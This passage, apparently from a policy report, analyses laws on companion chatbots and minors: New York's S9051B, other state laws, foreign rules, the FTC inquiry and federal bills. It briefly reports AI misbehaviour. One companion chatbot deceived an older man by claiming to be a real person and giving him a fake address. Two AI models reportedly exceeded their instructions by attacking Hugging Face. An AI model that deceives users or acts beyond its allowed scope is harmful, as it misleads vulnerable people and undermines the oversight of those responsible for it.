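| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character | Replies |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | Replies |
| Personal opinions and emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them | Replies |
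| Flattery or sycophancy | Replies |
| Unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions | Replies |
| Using health or personal information from more than 12 hours ago or from an earlier session | Memory |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature | Replies and design |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol misuse | Replies |
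| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | Replies |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | Replies and design |
| Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Replies, including images |
| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, as defined by the attorney general | Depends on the rules |

A company could comply with New York's ban by retraining the model, giving it special instructions for minors, or adding a classifier that blocks forbidden replies before the user sees them. None of these will work every time, and the SAFE-Teen tests showed this for instructions. California requires "reasonable measures" against similar replies, but New York's ban has no such qualification.

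New York's law uses the term "design feature" and defines it to cover features that produce a forbidden reply "at any point" in an interaction. An operator could still argue that an occasional bad reply isn't a design feature. How courts read those two phrases will largely determine whether operators must only take care to prevent forbidden replies or must prevent every one.

### When memory and questions protect a child

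The memory rule could also weaken a safeguard. Suppose a 16-year-old in Albany tells ChatGPT on Monday that she has thought about killing herself, then opens a new chat on Thursday and asks how many painkillers are dangerous. OpenAI created safety summaries to connect conversations like these, but S9051B bars the chatbot from using what a minor said about her mental health in an earlier session. Unlike Adam's Law, the bill has no exception for safety.

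OpenAI could reply that legislators were worried about companionship, and that a note that makes ChatGPT more careful doesn't simulate companionship. That argument fits the law's purpose better than its wording. The attorney general can write rules to carry out the law and should specify in them whether safety summaries are allowed.

The limit on emotional questions raises a similar problem. If a teenager mentions suicide, asking whether she is safe is a direct response. If she changes the subject and the chatbot asks again five messages later, the question may count as unsolicited. Yet Nepal and colleagues counted returning to the user's safety among the good responses after someone refuses a referral.

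*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a June study by the research organisation RAND in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. An explicit exception for questions about immediate safety would protect these users without allowing a chatbot to ask about a child's feelings just to keep her talking.

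### Age checks and penalties in New York

An operator can offer the barred features only if it has used an acceptable method to determine that the user isn't a minor and it doesn't actually know otherwise. The limits therefore apply to adults who haven't proved their age, as Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* points out.

The Business Council opposed an earlier version of the bill in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that the age-check mandate contradicted the bill's reliance on "actual knowledge". The final text can be read without that contradiction. A company that doesn't check ages has to treat everyone as a minor. If it checks properly and a teenager still gets through, it may have a defence because it didn't know the user was a minor, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026).

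S9051B takes its age-check methods from the SAFE for Kids Act, New York's law on social media feeds. That Act's rules take effect on 25 January 2027, more than three weeks after S9051B does. In the meantime, operators must use a reasonable method that guards against cheating. They can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. They must also offer a choice of methods, including one that either doesn't rely on government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

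Operators must delete information collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it. OpenAI may have to change its process, because its verification supplier can keep images for several days.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a court counted each affected child as a violation, a failure affecting 10,000 children could bring penalties of up to $250 million, five times the maximum for a negligent failure under Adam's Law. The law doesn't expressly give families a right to sue. Operators can't use their terms of service to escape or shift liability.

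### What twelve states have in common

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states that had laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Adam's Law and S9051B came later, bringing the total to at least 14 laws in those twelve states.

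| Subject | Usual rule | Notable differences |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Human-like chatbots that sustain relationships | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" |
| AI notice | Required in all twelve states | Washington also requires operators to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to anyone |
| Suicide and self-harm | Detection and a crisis referral in all twelve | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation for repeated or severe signs |
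| Knowledge of age | Extra duties if the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor | Colorado requires operators to estimate age; Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk from sexually explicit features |
| Protection of minors | Reasonable measures against sexual content, manipulation and dependence | Connecticut bans chatbots that are foreseeably capable of listed harms |

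New York and Rhode Island were the only two states without extra protections for minors in September. S9051B leaves only Rhode Island.

Oregon's law requires operators to provide "additional intervention" based on "clinical best practices and expertise" if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. This gives companies a reason to fix the weak follow-up that Nepal and colleagues found, but they must work out what clinicians would recommend. California and Hawaii refer only to "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts.

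Connecticut forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which had a similar test, because he worried it might keep minors from using chatbots at all. That concern applies at least as strongly to Connecticut's law, because its definition of a companion chatbot covers ordinary assistants and its list of harms includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

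### Colorado's rules

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to estimate users' ages. This removes the incentive SB 243 gives companies not to ask, but it doesn't settle how sure they must be that a user is a minor. An April version of the bill applied the protections when an operator knew or had "reasonable certainty" that someone was a minor. Under that wording, an age-prediction score of 70% might not be enough, whereas ChatGPT's policy is to use the teenage version whenever its age prediction is uncertain.

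Colorado's annual reports could be more useful than California's. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that the attorney general can demand any measurements needed to judge whether safeguards and detection work. The state could ask companies to report missed cases and false alarms, which they rarely publish, and not just referral counts.

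Colorado adopted final rules in late November, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The rules still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general and would become final 20 days after publication. A lawsuit by xAI, which makes Grok, has delayed enforcement of a separate Colorado law on automated decisions, but the court order doesn't cover the Chatbot Safety Act.

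Businesses say the timetable is too tight. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months after the rules are published. Crenshaw also objected that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" isn't binding. In *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, Wilson (2026) reports that parents want a stricter law and consider phrases such as "reasonable measures" too weak.

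### Rules outside the United States

China has gone furthest in regulating the product around the model. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Under the draft, if a user explicitly raised suicide, a person had to take over the conversation and the service had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final measures took effect in July 2026. A human takeover is a much stronger response than the crisis referral that American states require, but it needs enough trained staff to respond to every alert, including false ones.

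Australia relies on age checks. Industry codes registered by its eSafety Commissioner in September 2025 have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. The codes require services that can produce sexual material or content promoting self-harm to check users' ages and keep that content from minors.

The European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since August 2026, unless this is obvious. The Act does not require them to repeat this every three hours or to refer users to crisis services.

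Britain's Online Safety Act, whose main duties towards children took effect in July 2025, requires strong age checks for pornography and for content that encourages suicide or self-harm. It wasn't written for chatbots and left out some that only hold private conversations. In February 2026, the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

### Vague wording and lost homework help

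Business groups mainly complain that S9051B is unclear about what it forbids. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, raises a similar concern in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, "Your second paragraph is clearer" is useful feedback, but "I love your second paragraph" could count as a personal opinion, flattery and a claim to have feelings. A history teacher's simulated interview with Abraham Lincoln might break the rule on human characters, even though pupils would know they weren't talking to Lincoln.

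*New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies, warns the law could make companies restrict minors' access to tutoring, coding assistants and career platforms. The law doesn't ban any of these, and a tutoring chatbot can explain algebra without having opinions or feelings. The more likely danger is that a company facing $25,000 penalties under unclear rules will exclude minors altogether. Clear examples from the attorney general would reduce that risk.

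Differences between state laws create another problem. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, told New York legislators that one state's rules can affect its members nationwide. In many cases a company can follow the strictest rule everywhere, but that doesn't work when the required safeguards conflict. Colorado calls for operators to escalate when signs of crisis recur, which may require remembering earlier signs. New York bars a minor's chatbot from using health information from earlier sessions. A company could run different versions in the two states, but it would then need to know where each user is.

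Supporters answer that companies had the chance to act voluntarily. Assemblymember Alex Bores said in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that not every company had been "as focused or diligent" about guardrails as it could have been. The record mostly supports him. OpenAI's parental controls and Character.AI's limits on minors followed lawsuits, although ChatGPT's break reminders came shortly before the Raine suit.

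The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for S9051B, says the industry "killed or gutted" chatbot bills in other states. This history is a good reason to have binding rules, but it doesn't justify vague ones. New York's legislators could keep the bans on romance, secrecy and encouragement of suicide while defining more clearly for companies what counts as an opinion.

### Court challenges

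No lawsuit against either New York chatbot law seems to have been reported by early December 2026, but related cases suggest how one might go. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued in November over the SAFE for Kids Act (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *NetChoice Sues Over NY Teen Social Media Restriction Law*). It wants a federal judge to block the rules on personalised feeds and overnight alerts (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January*, 2026). Even if the judge also suspended the age-check rules, S9051B's temporary standards would apply in their place.

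NetChoice is also fighting a New York law that makes social media platforms display health warnings. It argues that the warnings force companies to deliver the state's message and "repeatedly interrupt users", according to Stempel's *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'*. Chatbot notices also interrupt users, but they should be easier to defend because "You are not talking to a human" is a plain fact, while scientists still dispute how much social media harms teenagers.

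The rules about replies are more vulnerable to legal challenge. A federal court in Arkansas blocked a social media law and found that NetChoice would probably win its argument that a ban on "addictive practices" was too vague, according to Biometric Update's *NetChoice wins in Arkansas, but faces forever war against age assurance*. A challenger could make the same argument against New York's ban on "flattery or sycophancy". Courts have also blocked social media age laws in Louisiana, Ohio, Tennessee, Georgia and Texas, in some cases only while appeals continue, according to The National Law Review's *Indiana Social Media Law Faces First Amendment Challenge*.

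New York could reply that chatbots differ from social media, where the blocked laws limited access to other people's speech. Under S9051B, if a court strikes down one part, such as the provision on flattery, the others remain in force.

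## The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and bills in Congress

Congress hasn't passed a law specifically on companion chatbots, so the strictest American rules come from the states. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened a study of how companies protect children who use chatbots. This study is the main federal effort to find that out, but the FTC had published no findings by early December 2026.

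### How the study works

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions for a study that has no specific law enforcement purpose. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *AI companion bots* (2025) explains that a company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the order, but the FTC can take the company to federal court if it doesn't comply. The process usually ends in a staff report with recommendations. The study can't end in a fine because it isn't a case against anyone, but its findings can influence later cases.

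The FTC sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Meta, Instagram (which Meta owns), OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days from service to respond, which put the deadline in late October 2025. It also invited companies to negotiate the scope of their answers.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026) that the agency chose the companies "very selectively" because it didn't want to publish a report on an industry that had already changed. The list leaves out smaller companion apps such as Replika, PolyBuzz and Talkie. PolyBuzz and Talkie did worst in De Freitas and colleagues' test of how apps respond when users say goodbye, so the study may miss some of the worst practices.

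### What the FTC asked for

The order defines an AI companion more broadly than California or New York does. Its definition covers any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational advice or entertainment. ChatGPT therefore counts even when a teenager uses it only for homework. Most of the order's questions cover the period since January 2022.

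| Subject | What each company must provide |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Its tests for harm, its standards for release, and the safeguards it rejected, with reasons |
| Monitoring after release | How it detects harm, including by classifiers and human review, and the results of any tests of its safeguards |
| Use by age group | Monthly figures for users, sessions per day, and minutes per session and per day |
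| Sexual conversations | How it decided what to allow with minors, and how common these conversations are in each age group |
| Age limits | Every method of age assurance it has used or considered, and any tests of them |
| Parental controls | Its research on each setting, whether the setting is on by default, and how many people opted in |
| Revenue | Monthly revenue by age group, and any link it has drawn between revenue and time spent chatting |
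| Data | What it collects or infers about users, how long it keeps the data, and who receives it |

The figures on parental controls would fill one of the largest gaps in the public evidence. Dividing the number of people who opted into a setting by the number of teenage users would roughly estimate the share of families it reaches. OpenAI hasn't published that figure for ChatGPT.

The order requires companies to report the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles of daily use, which would show how many teenagers a legal time limit affects. California's two-hour limit would affect fewer than one in twenty teenagers on an app if their 95th percentile were 110 minutes, but more than half if their median were 130 minutes. Companies must also explain how they define a session, which determines whether a break reminder ever appears.

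The results of safeguard tests could be even more valuable, since companies may have run unpublished experiments on break reminders, classifiers or age prediction. But the order covers only information that companies already have, so they don't have to run new tests. The FTC also didn't specifically ask how often a classifier misses a suicidal user or how many people tap a crisis-line button.

The public may also see less than the FTC does. The agency will report confidential business information only in aggregate or without company names. A single average across ChatGPT, Snapchat and Character.AI would reveal little about which safeguards work. Anonymous results for each company would be much more useful, because readers could at least see whether one approach to parental controls reached far more families than another.

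The study will probably also reveal little about older people, because the order puts everyone aged 25 or over in one category. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information*, which authorised the study, does mention the elderly as a vulnerable group.

In February 2026, Senators Scott and Gillibrand urged the FTC to examine the effects on older adults too (*Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, 2026). They described a man named Wongbandue, who had retired early after a stroke. His AI companion repeatedly assured him it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet.

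### What the commissioners said

The three commissioners then in office, all Republicans, voted unanimously for the study. According to *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025), President Trump had removed the two Democrats earlier that year. Ferguson said the agency wanted to protect children while keeping the United States ahead in AI.

In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) said she had encouraged the FTC to do the study. She was concerned by reports that employees had warned their companies about releasing companion chatbots without enough protection for young users. In its order, the FTC follows up on these reports by asking for documents about employees' concerns.

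*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) began with Adam Raine's death and was the most explicit about possible enforcement. Meador called chatbots "products like any other" and wrote that the FTC should not hesitate to act if later investigations found violations. He was referring to consumer protection law, so his remark doesn't settle whether ChatGPT counts as a product in the San Francisco lawsuits.

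### No report or enforcement case so far

Ferguson told MLex in June 2026 that data was already arriving and that he expected to publish the report sometime in 2027. He said these studies usually take about five years. The report would come too late to shape the main state laws, several of which take effect in January 2027, but it could help state officials write detailed rules or legislators correct mistakes.

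No enforcement case or settlement seems to have come from the study either. Ferguson said he wanted to understand the market before suing companies, and that he would rely on existing law against deception, unfairness and false advertising. If a company advertised reliable alerts to parents when its own tests showed that the alerts missed half of the emergencies, the FTC could call that deceptive without a new law on chatbots. Deception law would be harder to use against a company that offered no alerts and never claimed to.

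By April 2026, Holyoak had left the FTC, and only Ferguson and Meador remained on a commission designed for five. At a Senate hearing that month, Ferguson said the agency must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

### The 2026 subpoenas

The FTC is separately investigating whether AI companies have broken consumer protection law. The investigation began in the summer of 2026, and the agency confirmed it on 30 September. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI and had reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

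The demands ran to more than 50 pages and also covered marketing that might mislead consumers, according to Elbadil's Arabic-language report *تحقيق فيدرالي يستهدف أنتروبك وأوبن إيه آي بسبب مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

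This investigation differs from the 2025 study mainly in purpose. The study is meant to inform policy, while the investigation could lead to a case against a particular company. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties. The study and the investigation both cover OpenAI, but Anthropic did not receive one of the 2025 orders.

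The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI may have little to do with children or suicidal users. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) places it alongside incidents in which AI systems exceeded their instructions, including a cyberattack by two OpenAI models on the AI development platform Hugging Face. The FTC's requests about safeguards, privacy and marketing are broad enough to cover crisis referrals or parental controls, but the agency hasn't said that they do. It hasn't announced any violation.

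### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would do more than any other federal bill to keep minors away from companion chatbots. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18 and require them to verify users' ages. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots have sexually explicit conversations with children or push them towards self-harm.

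The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, after narrowing it. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), the committee made these changes:

- Companies would have to verify ages only for companion chatbots, not for AI systems generally.
- A chatbot would have to disclose that it isn't human at the start of each conversation, but no longer every 30 minutes.
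- Merely offering a chatbot that might have sexual conversations with minors would no longer be a crime.
- The maximum criminal fine would rise to $250,000 per offence.

The bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so OpenAI would have a better chance of keeping ChatGPT outside the federal ban than outside California's law. If it succeeded, teenagers could still use ChatGPT for schoolwork, but the ban would do little to protect those who become attached to it.

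The age check is the main point of dispute. Companies could use an identity document or information a user had already given to a bank, an operating system or an app store. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*, a birth date typed by the user would not be enough. It is therefore unclear whether companies could rely on California's age signal, which starts with an age entered on the device.

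Supporters argue that companies won't protect children unless the law forces them to. Blumenthal said that nobody could trust them to follow their consciences, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. EFF acknowledges that the revised bill is narrower but says it still threatens privacy and free expression and leaves important definitions unclear. Alex Padilla and Ted Cruz voted for the bill, but Padilla worried about the security of data from age checks, and Cruz said the bill needed further changes.

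### Other federal bills on minors

Most of the alternatives would let minors keep using chatbots under restrictions. This table gives the latest reported step for each proposal:

| Proposal | Main approach | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban on AI companions for minors | Senate committee approval, April 2026; House version awaits committee action |
| Cruz's bill | Family accounts that parents manage | Introduced in April 2026 |
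| SAFE KIDS Act (Curtis and Schiff) | National rules on safety, privacy and parental control | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Kim and Husted's bill | Parental safeguards, with no romance or encouragement of self-harm | Introduced in July 2026 |

Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act as a response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that Kim and Husted's bill combines parental safeguards with limits on what a chatbot can say to a child, which makes it closer to Adam's Law.

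The House and Senate also disagree about broader children's online safety packages. The House passed its package in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August, a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

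None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire, and members will have to reintroduce them. The GUARD Act's unanimous committee vote suggests that a new version could attract support from both parties, but the senators who approved the bill acknowledged that final passage would be difficult.

Ambrose, who favours parental controls, argues that many chatbot bills copy measures that failed on social media, including age verification and blanket bans. The comparison is a reason to doubt age checks that teenagers can easily evade. It is a weaker argument against banning companion apps, because a chatbot that plays a romantic partner creates a different risk from a feed of other people's posts.

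### Should federal law override state laws?

Congress could also weaken the state chatbot laws through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Senate rejected the broadest attempt in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though his order can't itself repeal them.

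Three further attempts followed in the summer of 2026:

- A bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed such a freeze.
- The White House offered to support federal online safety laws, including age verification, if Congress blocked state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported that free-speech groups objected.
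- The FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override state AI laws that conflict with them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the agency has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The leading House bill is now the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. It covers only developers that train very large models. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties for these developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But it would not override state protections for minors, so most of Adam's Law and New York's S9051B would probably survive.

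Protections for adults are less secure. California's SB 243 requires annual reports on crisis referrals for users of all ages, and a company might argue that this counts as incident reporting. The state could answer that the federal bill also leaves in place rules for companies that deploy AI rather than develop it. OpenAI does both, so a court might have to decide which role the reporting duty applies to.

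This risk has since fallen. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed that it override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Trahan may not need his support, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The president could still veto the bill.

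The technology industry's main argument for a national standard is that companies can't easily follow different and sometimes contradictory rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade association CCIA, pointed to laws that require age checks while restricting the data needed for them. He also warned that small companies might leave some states, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

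Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that states acted because Congress hadn't, and that three years without new state laws would be "a lifetime in AI". He wants states to keep control of children's online safety while the federal government handles catastrophic risks. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, would accept a common standard if it matched the strongest state protections.

Schruers is right that some state rules conflict. Colorado's and New York's, for example, may conflict over whether chatbots can remember a minor's earlier signs of crisis. Neither version of the FRONTIER Act would resolve that conflict, because both leave state rules for minors in place. Congress could resolve it with a narrow national rule that lets chatbots remember signs of danger, without blocking every other state protection.
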